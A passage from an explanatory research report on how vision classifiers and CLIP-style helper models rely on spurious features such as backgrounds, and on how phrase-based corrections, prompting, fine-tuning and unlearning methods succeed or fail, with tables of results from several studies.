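The models scored low on the original images partly because of how the researchers chose those images. GPT-4o scored only 15.3%, but it had already got every one of those questions wrong, and questions that one model gets wrong tend to be hard for others. The random questions may be easier, so matched pictures without the spurious feature would be a fairer comparison. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

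### Can a warning cover features it doesn't name?

Yang and colleagues then tried two prompts on three of the models. In one, they asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the other, they warned the model that the image might contain spurious features associated with some of the options, and asked it to describe those features and then answer without using them. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Model and prompt | Original images | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
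|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 16.1 | 42.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0 | 48.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, plain question | 35.5 | 29.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, step by step | 33.1 | 38.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, warning | 50.0 | 52.5 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain question | 37.9 | 41.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, step by step | 37.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
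| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, warning | 51.6 | 56.9 | 72.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped on the generated pictures but not reliably on the original ones. The warning raised accuracy on the original images by 14 to 26 points and lowered it on ordinary questions by at most 2 points. Yang and colleagues call this improvement moderate and conclude that prompting is unlikely to be a general solution, since the best score is only 11 points above random guessing. It is still a good result for a few sentences that name no particular feature, and better than most of the warnings in the previous section produced. GPT-4o's large gain is the least convincing, because the questions were selected for its errors and almost any change to its answers would improve its score.

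### Learning from some features to ignore others

The most direct test of the fourth kind of reach is to train a model on some spurious features and test it on others. Yang and colleagues divided the 124 correlations so that none appeared in both training and testing, and repeated the experiment with five splits. Each test had about 25 original images, so one answer changes that test's accuracy by about 4 percentage points. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

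| Material for fine-tuning | Llama, unseen correlations | Qwen, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 35.2 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 34.4 | 71.2 | 79.8 |
| Original images | 59.2 | 45.6 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
| Generated pictures | 80.0 | 78.4 | 56.8 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.8 | 64.7 | 74.5 |

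Training on the generated pictures roughly doubled the models' accuracy on spurious correlations they hadn't seen in training. Training on ordinary questions had little effect, so the gain doesn't come from fine-tuning in general. But training on the generated pictures also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions, by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. As the researchers increased the share of spurious correlations in the training data, accuracy on unseen ones rose and accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

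Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to look at the whole scene and avoid shortcuts that they normally need to do well. A simpler explanation is that the models may have learned to reject whichever answer seems most obvious, because the tempting answer is wrong in every generated training picture.

That rule alone could produce scores close to the ones in the table. If every question had either two or four options, the 40.7% average for random guessing would mean that about 63% of questions had two. Rejecting the tempting answer always gives the right one when there are two options, and leaves a one-in-three guess when there are four. The expected score is therefore 63% plus a third of 37%, or about 75%. The rule would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Separating the two explanations would require testing the fine-tuned models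 on pictures where the umbrella does go with rain.

### When the cue is right

Gupta, Zhang and Jin ran the equivalent test on language models, which received text and no images, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (October 2026). They examined hints in a question, such as "I believe the answer is B". Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without the hint.

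Two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, were trained with four versions of this method. One version matches the model's written answers with and without the hint, two match its internal activity, and the last matches how often it gives the hinted answer. All four made the models follow wrong hints of the type used in training less often, though the reduction ranged from modest to nearly complete.

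The researchers then took questions that a model answered wrongly on its own and added a hint that named either the right answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint on more than half of these questions. After training, they followed both kinds less often, by about the same amount, so they had not learned to tell right hints from wrong ones. The drop for right hints ranged from 2 percentage points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong hints.

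This follows from the training objective, since a model can give the same answer with and without a hint by ignoring every hint. A vision model trained to give the same answer with and without a background could likewise learn to ignore all backgrounds, and so lose useful context. Experiments on images are needed to find out whether it would lose as much as these language models did.

The correction was also weaker on five other kinds of hint, such as a planted earlier answer or misleading examples. Every training hint came before the question, and most versions worked much less well when the hint came after the answer options. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, the two versions that match internal activity removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. Testing only wrong hints placed before the question would not have revealed this limit or the loss of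 useful hints.

Gupta and colleagues changed the training data for the version that matches written answers. When the target answers took account of whether the hint was right, the correction mostly weakened for both right and wrong hints. Placing training hints at four different positions made the correction also work for hints at the end of the prompt. But on Llama it halved the effect for hints at the start, and right hints still lost their influence along with wrong ones.

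## When does the phrase pick out the wrong thing?

A correction phrase can go wrong because a person words it badly or because the helper model matches it to the wrong pictures. The matching can fail even when the phrase is accurate, and some badly chosen phrases do no harm.

### What people typed

Lee and colleagues list every phrase that the 26 participants typed into Clarify. Many, such as "forest", "trees" and "greenery", name the scenery. Others name the class itself ("birds", "wings"), say what is missing ("no water", "not blond") or describe an impression ("been generated by ai"). The table shows what each would probably do to a class of waterbirds that the classifier recognises by the water behind them.

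| Phrase | What the split probably separates | Effect on retraining |
|---|---|---|
| "forest", "trees" | waterbirds in forests from waterbirds over water | the intended correction |
| "no water" | the same two kinds, possibly with the sides swapped | nearly the same correction |
| "birds", "wings" | large, clear birds from small or half-hidden ones | more weight on birds that are hard to see |
| "been generated by ai" | pictures by their general look | close to arbitrary |

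Suppose the class has 1,000 pictures, 50 of them in forests. If "birds" divides them by how clearly the bird shows, about 5% of the pictures on each side will be forests, so giving the two sides equal weight leaves forests at about 5% of the total. With an accurate split by "forest", equal weighting raises them to 50%. The participant who wrote "been generated by ai" had noticed something real, because every Waterbirds picture is a bird pasted onto a background. But this includes the pictures the classifier got right, so the phrase can't be used to separate them from the errors.

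The CelebA classifier is known to do poorly on blond men, but only seven of the 26 participants' best phrases mention men or women. The other 19 include "smiles", "glasses", "pink" and "white backgrounds". Even so, worst-group accuracy across the 26 phrases averaged about 84%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. No score among 26 can lie more than five standard deviations from the mean, so even the lowest was about 68% or higher, above the 65.8% reached with equal class weights and no phrase.

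Some of these phrases may have worked as stand-ins for gender, since hair length and curls differ between men and women in celebrity portraits. Another possible explanation is that almost any split of the blond class helps, because retraining then puts more emphasis on that class. Retraining with randomly chosen words would show which explanation is right. On Waterbirds, where scores varied much more between participants, the choice of words probably mattered more.

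The error score that Clarify displays is only a rough guide to the best phrase. "Men" had the highest error score for eight participants, but it produced the best retrained classifier for only two.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts' feedback can be too generic or simply describe the class, and that some participants noticed only very conspicuous things. They also say that Clarify can't help with failures that only a specialist would recognise or that a short description can't capture. Within those limits, users can respond to a poor phrase by looking at the split and trying another. A user who types "birds" and sees waterbirds in forests on both sides can try "forest" next. Everyone in the user study could see the split, so the results don't show how much seeing it helped.

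### Why "no" and "ignore" don't belong in the phrase

CLIP's text embeddings reflect which things a phrase mentions much better than whether the phrase affirms or denies them. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark for this. A language model proposes things that might be in a picture but aren't, an object detector confirms that they are absent, and software then writes captions that mention the absence. One task is to find pictures that contain one thing but not another. The other is to choose the right description of a picture from options that differ only in what they affirm or deny.

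Many models scored close to random guessing on questions involving negation, according to *HANCLIP* (2026). *Bi-MCQ* (2026) reports that they also showed a strong "affirmation bias", meaning they tended to treat an object as present even when the text said it was absent. This is probably because captions on the web mostly describe what a picture shows and seldom what it lacks.

The two-number embeddings from the beginning of the report show the effect. "Forest" was (0, 2), the warbler among trees was (3, 4) and the gull over the sea was (12, 5). Suppose "no forest" is (5, 12), which has a cosine of 0.92 with "forest". Its cosine is 0.97 with the warbler and 0.71 with the gull, so "no forest" matches the picture with the forest better than the one without it.

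How much damage this does depends on the method:

- Clarify treats its two subsets alike, so it makes no difference if CLIP reads "no water" as "water".
- Projection removes (x · t) t from each embedding, and this product is the same for t and −t. A phrase with "no" in it therefore removes nearly the same direction, though a less accurate one.
- Attention guidance would do the opposite of what the user wants. "A photo with no forest" would probably produce a map of the forest, and training would then steer the classifier towards it.
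- Training on sentences would add the wrong examples. "A gull with no water behind it" would probably land close to gulls over water, which the training set already has in large numbers.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the negation and enter "trees" rather than "ignore the trees". In all four methods, the loss function or the projection determines whether the classifier should use or avoid the feature, so the phrase only has to name it.

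Researchers have also tried to teach CLIP negation. The training method in *HANCLIP* raised one standard CLIP version's overall retrieval score on NegBench from 326 to 362. For the best model in the comparison, the share of queries with the right picture in first place rose from 43.75% to 46.29%. *Bi-MCQ* notes that earlier methods of adding captions with negation to the training data still left models worse at negated text. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds evidence of a negation direction in CLIP's existing embedding space and steers embeddings along it without retraining. These are improvements in search and matching. Using such a model to correct a classifier would be a further step, and it is easier to leave out the word "no".

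### Word order and double meanings

One Clarify participant typed "dark backgrounds and small birds". To interpret this phrase correctly, CLIP has to attach "dark" to the background and "small" to the bird. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues argued that models like CLIP often treat a caption as a bag of words, so word order makes little difference. Such a model would match the phrase to a dark cormorant in front of a small patch of sky almost as well as to a small bird against a dark background.

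This weakness is related to the additive structure that Zaazou and Thomas found in CLIP's embeddings, because a sum is the same in any order. Another participant's phrase, "skin color that is similar to their hair color", is even harder because it describes a comparison rather than a single thing in the picture.

Adding detail to a phrase can therefore make it worse. Lee and colleagues list results for models that classified Waterbirds by comparing each picture with phrases, without training on the dataset. One set of phrases named only the kind of bird, and the other also named the background. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

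| Model | Bird only | Bird and background |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 36.6 | 55.9 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 27.3 | 10.4 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 | 5.8 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 | 29.4 |

Waterbirds on land are the exception that a model usually gets wrong, so a description of one should help a model that combines the words correctly. It helped only one of the four models. The word "land" may have raised the similarity to every picture with land in it, whatever the bird.

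NegCLIP, the remedy from 2022, trains CLIP with altered captions as wrong answers so that word order matters. Four years later, *Bi-MCQ* still attributes the problem partly to how models compare images and text, not only to a shortage of suitable captions. For a user with an existing helper model, two short phrases ("dark background", then "small bird") are safer than one long one.

A single word can also pick out the wrong thing. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked for pictures that CLIP matched to an ImageNet category for unexpected reasons. They used a sparse autoencoder to break each embedding into components and estimated how much each component added to the similarity between a picture and a category name. They flagged components that added far more than they did for real members of the category, then inspected those components by hand.

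Tests of CLIP turned up more than 220 failures of four kinds. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", which is both a bird and a machine. Others came from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", from writing inside the picture, and from visual features that often accompany the category. Larger versions of CLIP did better. More detailed prompts also helped, though templates such as "an image of..." worked well against writing in the picture and less well against double meanings. Someone correcting a bird classifier would do better with "crane, a wading bird" than with "crane" alone, but should still check the pictures the phrase selects.

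### Why "water" is hard to separate from "waterbird"

People would probably say that a waterbird is a kind of bird and water is where it is found. CLIP has no such definitions; it learned from pictures and the text beside them, and pictures of waterbirds usually contain water.

Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, studied which descriptions CLIP places close to a category's pictures. They had a language model, Mistral-7B, answer 25 questions about each category, and rewarded it when CLIP's embedding of an answer was similar to the embeddings of the pictures. A second term in the reward kept the answers readable. They then had ChatGPT sort the descriptions. A description counted as spurious if it gave no information about the category, as in "Click to enlarge photo of" followed by the name. It counted as non-visual if it gave only facts unrelated to appearance,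 such as the bobolink being a North American bird.

For flowers, 45% of the descriptions for CLIP were spurious and 64% of the informative ones were non-visual, so about 20% described what the flower looks like. Using the descriptions to classify pictures still raised CLIP's accuracy to 73.7%, from 63.3% with 80 standard templates.

The pattern varies a lot between models and subjects. On a dataset of bird species, 83.5% of the descriptions for CLIP were informative, compared with 23.1% for SigLIP. The method finds text that raises the similarity, but this doesn't prove that CLIP depends on that text to recognise the category. Still, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found that the models relied on non-visual attributes, including habitat, which is the spurious feature for waterbirds.

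A small example shows the consequence. Let the first number in an embedding stand for a waterbird's shape and the second for water.

| Picture | Embedding | Cosine with "water" (0, 1) | Cosine with "waterbird" (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird in forest | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Landbird on water | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 |

The word "water" picks out the background correctly here, but "waterbird" matches a photo of a landbird on water better than one of a waterbird in a forest. An attention map for "waterbird" could therefore cover the lake, which is one possible cause of the misplaced maps that Petryk and colleagues saw with GALS. Their phrase "a photo of a bird" is a better choice because birds in general have no special connection with water. If the embedding of "water" also contains some of the bird's shape, deleting it removes information about the bird too, as with the imperfect directions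 discussed earlier. RoboShot's paired background phrases should reduce this overlap.

### Asking a language model for a description

Several methods have a language model describe the object instead of relying on the user's choice of words. But a language model's text also reflects which things usually appear together. In *Black Sheep in the Herd*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined lists of visual attributes that researchers use to adapt CLIP to new categories. For "mountain bike", the language model listed wheels and a handle but also trees and a road.

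They checked by hand whether each attribute in four datasets belonged to the object, using a few pictures and heat maps. They then tried adding an instruction such as "focus on mountain bike itself" to the language model's prompt. The table shows averages in percent for ArGue, an existing method that uses attribute lists. "New categories" are those it hadn't trained on.

| List of attributes | Spurious attributes | Accuracy on new categories |
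|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 6.06 | 66.07 |
| Prompt with the added instruction | 5.76 | 66.33 |
| Spurious attributes removed by hand | 0 | 67.69 |

The instruction reduced the spurious share by only about a twentieth. Removing the attributes by hand improved accuracy about six times as much as the instruction did, even though it changed only a small part of the list. In some cases these few attributes strongly influenced CLIP's predictions. When Tian and colleagues ranked attributes by influence, "sea" and "lake" were among the top three for fireboats, and "grass" and "path" for park benches.

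Language models have improved since this experiment, and a newer one may follow the instruction better. But part of the difficulty is deciding what the description should include. In concept-guided fine-tuning, for example, the word "duck" doesn't show whether the user wants water on the list.

Tian and colleagues propose automating the manual check. First, a model that takes images and text separates the object's own attributes from the rest. A concept bottleneck model then measures which of the remaining attributes strongly affect the predictions, and the method treats those as spurious. To make CLIP rely on them less, they turn each one into a separate category. If streetlights often appear with vehicles, the adapted model has to distinguish "streetlight" from "vehicle", so it can't use one as evidence for the other. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar data across 11 datasets. For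 a single classifier with a short list of concepts, reading the list is quicker and catches the same mistake.

### When the helper model uses the background too

A correction can also fail because the helper model relies on the same background as the classifier and so reinforces the error.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set called CounterAnimal to measure how much CLIP depends on backgrounds. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept the background on which one version of CLIP did best and the one on which it did worst. That version recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

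Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds using that version's accuracy, so its average drop of 30 points is partly due to that choice. Other versions of CLIP are a fairer test, and their accuracy dropped by 9 to 24 points. Larger networks had smaller drops. More training data didn't reliably reduce the drop, but better-filtered data did. With the same network (ViT-L/14), the drop was 16.0 points after training on LAION-2B, a huge collection of web images, and 9.4 points after training on a more carefully filtered collection.

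A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds can have causes other than the background. Flamingos photographed against the sky are usually flying, so they have a different shape from flamingos standing in water. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate the two effects. Their method groups similar patches of a picture into clusters and stops CLIP from using each cluster in turn. A cluster is more important if blocking it causes a larger fall in the picture's similarity to the predicted category. They then used GroundedSAM to outline the animal and checked whether the important clusters lay on it or behind it.

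On CounterAnimal, one version of CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the easy errors and 7.3% of the hard errors were traced to the background. Those errors make up 2.0% of all easy pictures and 3.4% of all hard ones, so the background accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. In most of the errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as when it labelled a jaguar a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also argues that reliance on backgrounds alone can't explain the gaps on CounterAnimal.

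But this method probably misses some of the background's influence. When two animals look alike, a little evidence from the grass can determine which one the model picks, even though most of the evidence comes from the animal. The map would then highlight the animal, and the method would count the error as a confusion between species.

Agarwal and colleagues controlled the background directly by using an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, but it barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. The background accounted for 15.6% of the errors, over twice the share on CounterAnimal. Flaws in the edited pictures may explain some of the drop, but probably not why it varies so much between categories.

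Object size mattered most. When Agarwal and colleagues varied it, the background accounted for 28% to 51% of the errors in the 18 versions of CLIP and related models they tested. A helper model is therefore least reliable for small or distant objects, which a classifier is also most likely to recognise by their surroundings.

These results are a stronger argument against phrases that name the object than against phrases that name the scenery. CLIP should respond to the background when the user types "forest", but when the user types "duck", it has to find the duck without using the pond as a cue. Agarwal and colleagues recommend better training data and smaller patches rather than just larger models. Someone choosing a helper model can also check first whether it finds the object on a few unusual backgrounds.

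### Specialist helpers and example pictures

There is little evidence that a helper model trained on a technical subject works better for that subject than a general one. *AnimalClue* (2025) compared standard CLIP with Bio-CLIP, a version for biological images, on photographs of animal traces. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, Bio-CLIP separated feathers and eggs more clearly than CLIP did. But species were still hard to tell apart, especially from footprints and eggs, and a version of CLIP trained on the traces themselves gave the clearest separation. A helper model may therefore need training on nearly the same kind of picture as the classifier, which would make typing a phrase a much less convenient way to correct the classifier.

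Specialist training doesn't prevent shortcuts either. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, using embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin lesions. Two of the components that most influenced the classifier represented a red or pink tint, which made it less likely to label a lesion as melanoma. Adding red to the pictures reduced the classifier's accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9%.

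A phrase such as "red" would be a poor way to correct this because it covers both redness in the lesion, which can be a sign of melanoma, and a red tint over the whole picture, which is not. Dreyer and colleagues instead calculated the direction between images in which the component was strongly active and images in which it was weak. They then added random amounts of that direction to the training embeddings, so that the tint no longer predicted the diagnosis, and retrained the classifier. Adding a red tint now lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

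This is the best-supported remedy for a feature that is hard to put into words, though the result comes from one classifier and one feature. It also doesn't fully settle what the component responds to. In the corrected classifier, the same component counted slightly in favour of melanoma, which Dreyer and colleagues consider valid if it responds specifically to redness in the lesion. Making sure of that would require example pictures that differ only in the tint of the surrounding skin.

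### Features that nobody can see

All these remedies assume that someone has noticed the feature. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes features that a person looking at the pictures wouldn't notice. A camera's lens and settings leave faint traces in the pixels, and so do sharpening, resizing and JPEG compression. These traces correlate with the subject of the picture. In a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and exposure times differ between photographs of birds and photographs of kitchens.

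Stojnić and colleagues tested whether networks learn from such traces by recompressing the ImageNet training pictures with 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each category and varied how often a picture got its category's setting instead of a random one. The stronger the link, the better a linear classifier could predict the JPEG setting from the network's embeddings, and the more the setting interfered with recognising the subject. Accuracy on the original test pictures fell when the link was strong. The embeddings also contained more information about resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers hadn't linked to the categories.

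A similar effect appeared in networks trained with CLIP's own method on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images. Camera settings and subject were linked weakly in one set, normally in another and strongly in the third. The strongest link consistently led to the most interference. So the helper model may rely on the same invisible traces as the classifier it is supposed to correct.

A user looking at the classifier's errors would see nothing to describe. An engineer who suspected the compression could type "low JPEG quality", but that would work only if CLIP had learned what low JPEG quality looks like, and captions seldom mention it. Clarify's split wouldn't help either, because the pictures on both sides would look the same.

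The remedies that worked here don't use words. One is to vary the training pictures. When Stojnić and colleagues added random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey, the network became much less sensitive to both processing and camera traces. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, the set of art, cartoons and sculptures, rose from 34.5% to 37.7%, and on a set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%.

One method adds a single linear layer after a trained network. It recompresses ImageNet pictures with known settings and trains a classifier to predict the setting from the layer's output. It then adjusts the layer to make those predictions as uncertain as possible while keeping the embeddings close to the originals, and repeats the two steps. This made CLIP and several other networks less sensitive to compression, and recognition of the subject stayed the same or improved slightly.

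Someone still has to decide which trace to vary, but the choice doesn't have to be exact. A layer trained only on JPEG settings also reduced sensitivity to other traces, including those left by the camera. It helped most in the networks that were most sensitive to begin with. In less sensitive ones, such as DINOv2, it sometimes lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

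## When does a correction create a new error, and how would one notice?

A correction can do harm even when the phrase is right and the helper model finds exactly the right pictures. In the projection example, deleting a slightly wrong direction made trees count as evidence against a landbird. The problems described here can arise because a picture contains much more than the feature the user wants to remove.

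### When the classifier turns to another spurious feature

Waterbirds has one planted spurious feature, but ordinary photographs often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a method deals with only some of them. The title refers to an arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Its UrbanCars dataset shows city cars, such as sedans, and country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears in a city or country scene, next to a city object, such as a fire hydrant, or a country object, such as a cow. Scene and object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other. Of the 4,000 pictures per class, about 3,610 have the usual scene and object. In about 190 only the scene is unusual, in another 190 only the object is, and in 10 both are.

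Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the rarest combination of scene and object, so Li and colleagues also measured how far accuracy falls when only the scene is unusual and when only the object is. They report that methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features often reduced it for one and increased it for the other. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) found the same pattern with JTT, which closed the accuracy gap for scenes but widened it for objects to 16.4 points.

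ImageNet has a similar problem, because many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When Li and colleagues added such a watermark to every validation picture, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. A network trained on pictures with altered textures, a known remedy for reliance on texture, gained 52 points on cartons. The extra 12 points amount to six pictures out of 50, and this network's overall accuracy fell by less (17.3 points), so the result is only weak evidence that the remedy replaced reliance on texture with reliance on watermarks. CLIP also gained 12 to 16 points on cartons, so a helper model can rely on the same spurious feature as the classifier it is helping.

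A classifier can also seem to switch to another feature without relying on that feature any more than before. Suppose it adds 2 points for the right bird. It then adds 3 points if the background matches the label and subtracts 3 if it doesn't, and does the same for a watermark. The classifier gives the right answer when the total is positive.

| Picture | Before correction | After removing the background's effect |
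|---|---|---|
| Everything usual | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 5 |
| Unusual background | 2 − 3 + 3 = 2 | 5 |
| Unusual watermark | 2 + 3 − 3 = 2 | −1 |
| Both unusual | 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 | −1 |

The watermark counts for 3 points both before and after the correction. But the model used to get pictures with an unusual watermark right because the background outweighed the watermark, and the correction removes the background's points. If the bird were worth 4 points, the model would get all four kinds of picture right after the correction, so a user doesn't always have to find every spurious feature, as long as the bird outweighs the ones that remain.

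Alavi proved that this addition rule holds for a simple linear model. In that model, removing one more spurious feature never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy on other groups. He then tested the prediction on pictures of birds pasted onto land or water, with a "PHOTOSTOCK" watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. Randomising the backgrounds in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was unusual. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 91.9% to 86.2%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

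The losses were much larger on pictures of cats and dogs with eight added spurious features. After Alavi randomised four of these features, accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were unusual. He discloses that AI assistants helped with the proofs, code and analysis, so an independent replication would be useful.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed that removing one spurious feature can make a model rely more on others. They attribute the harm to the way training favours some solutions over others when many fit the data. For example, if training favours small weights, a classifier might give a third of its weight each to the bird, the forest and the light. Without the forest, it would give half each to the bird and the light.

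Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, alters each known spurious feature in the training pictures and combines several final layers. It doesn't need individual pictures to be labeled for these features, but someone has to know which features to alter. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) later measured its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars at 72.1%, compared with 68.9% for Group DRO and 47.7% for ordinary training. This was the best result among the established methods they tested, but the model still misclassified more than a quarter of the pictures in the worst group.

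### When the removed feature was useful

Some features are spurious for only part of a dataset. Clarify lists terrapins in ponds as a misconception, but terrapins do live in water, so a pond is good evidence when the animal is half hidden.

Suppose a classifier has to tell terrapins from tortoises, and the animal's shape is clear in 80% of the pictures in each group. In the rest, the classifier can either check for a pond or guess.

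| Group | Pictures | Pond used when the shape is unclear | Pond deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrapin in a pond | 400 | 100% | 90% |
| Terrapin on land | 100 | 80% | 90% |
| Tortoise in a pond | 20 | 80% | 90% |
| Tortoise on land | 480 | 100% | 90% |
| All pictures | 1,000 | 97.6% | 90% |

Deleting the pond raises worst-group accuracy by 10 points but loses 76 correct answers. Training for the best worst-group accuracy would have the same result, because using the pond to classify unclear pictures helps one group and hurts another. The correction makes the classifier worse if it will see terrapins mostly in ponds, but better if it will be used at a zoo that keeps them on dry land.

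Deleting the background and requiring equal performance lead to different results when the background affects how other evidence should be read. Suppose the classifier judges by how shiny the shell is. A dry tortoise scores 0, a dry terrapin scores 2, and water adds 2 to either score.

| Animal | Shine | Shine minus 2 if there is a pond |
|---|---|---|
| Tortoise on land | 0 | 0 |
| Terrapin on land | 2 | 2 |
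| Tortoise in a pond | 2 | 0 |
| Terrapin in a pond | 4 | 2 |

If the classifier ignores the pond, no cut-off can separate a dry terrapin from a wet tortoise. With the pond included, a cut-off of 1 gets all four right, so the classifier performs equally well on every group because it uses the background. It would fail the swap test, since a dry terrapin pasted onto a pond would score 0 and count as a tortoise, but real terrapins in ponds have wet shells. A user who treated the failed swap as proof of a misconception would remove a feature the classifier needs.

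Corrections have also lowered accuracy in experiments. Wang and Lu removed the spurious feature from the pictures before classification. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on pictures with the usual background fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. On UrbanCars, the corresponding drop was 7.6 points. Some of the loss may occur because the edited pictures look unfamiliar to the network. In Alavi's first test with cats and dogs, which had four added features, the network scored 99.2% on pictures like those in training, but the animals alone were enough for only about 73%. Clarify also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds.

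Khani and Liang found that removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy even when the data is balanced so that every label occurs equally often with every spurious feature. They report that a technique called robust self-training can remove the feature without this loss of overall accuracy.

### When the helper model decides what matters

Many of the systems in this report use a helper model to determine what is relevant, for example whether water belongs on a list of concepts for ducks. Retraining then builds that decision into the classifier, where nobody can see that it came from the helper.

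Alavi measured how much such mistakes can lower accuracy. His method trains a model on edited pictures, such as ones with a new background, and an automatic validator is meant to reject edits that change the object itself. He simulated mistakes by pasting in a bird of the other kind and keeping the old label. When 5% of the edits were wrong in this way and only the backgrounds had been randomised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

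A few wrong edits can cause errors because the classifier weighs each feature by how well it predicts the label. The watermark matches the label 90% of the time, which gives it ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 units of evidence. The rarer kind of bird makes up only 21% of the pictures, which adds ln(0.79/0.21) = 1.32 units against it. To outweigh both, the bird must provide at least 3.52 units, so it must match the label at least 97.1% of the time. At most about 3% of the edits can therefore be wrong. Alavi added the adjustment for rare classes only after his original prediction of 10% had turned out too optimistic. If the watermark is randomised as well, the limit rises to 21%.

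Automatic validators can make far more mistakes than that. In another of Alavi's tests, a network learned to propose edits, and CLIP accepted or rejected them. The network painted over the object, and CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

An edit can also leave the object intact but fail to change the spurious feature. When Alavi used an image generator instead of exact edits, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 80.0% with the generated edits, compared with 93.5% for exact edits and 74.1% for ordinary training.

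The tolerance calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly across the pictures, but a helper's mistakes are likely to be consistent. If it treats webbed feet as part of the water, it will hide them in every picture where they touch it. The helper could then remove most of the evidence for one group even if its overall error rate is low, especially if it relies on backgrounds itself, as CLIP often does.

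Checking a sample of the helper's decisions catches many of these mistakes. In Alavi's bird experiment, all 50 sampled bird swaps were wrong, and excluding them raised worst-group accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2%. But checking can also remove the right correction. In one run on CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature, the check removed the edit that changed gender and kept an edit about beards. Average worst-group accuracy over the three runs was slightly lower than with ordinary training.

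### Unlearning a cue in a large vision-language model

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes a method, PURGE, that aims to avoid these losses by specifying what a model should keep as well as what it should forget. PURGE uses SpurLens to find cues that often accompany an object, such as water with boats, and sorts pictures by whether they contain the object and the cue. In the most successful version, pictures of boats without water form the "retain" set, and pictures of water without boats form the "forget" set.

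Each training question asks whether the object is in the picture. The loss for a pair of pictures, one from each set, is

L = −log P(yes | boat, no water) + (2/β) log(1 + (P/P₀)^β)

Here P is the model's probability of answering "yes" to a picture of water without a boat, P₀ is the original model's probability for the same picture, and β is 0.1. The first term rewards finding real boats. The second pushes P down, but less strongly the further P falls below P₀, to limit the damage to other knowledge. The image encoder stays frozen, so the model still receives the same information about the water.

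The table shows percent accuracy on pictures from the training split. On held-out pictures, worst-group accuracy was similar, between 59% and 63% after correction.

| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, before | 60 | 52 | 32 | 45 |
| LLaVA-1.6, after | 83 | 77 | 59 | 70 |
| Qwen3-VL, before | 70 | 65 | 46 | 58 |
| Qwen3-VL, after | 87 | 80 | 63 | 75 |
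| Qwen3.5, before | 61 | 62 | 47 | 58 |
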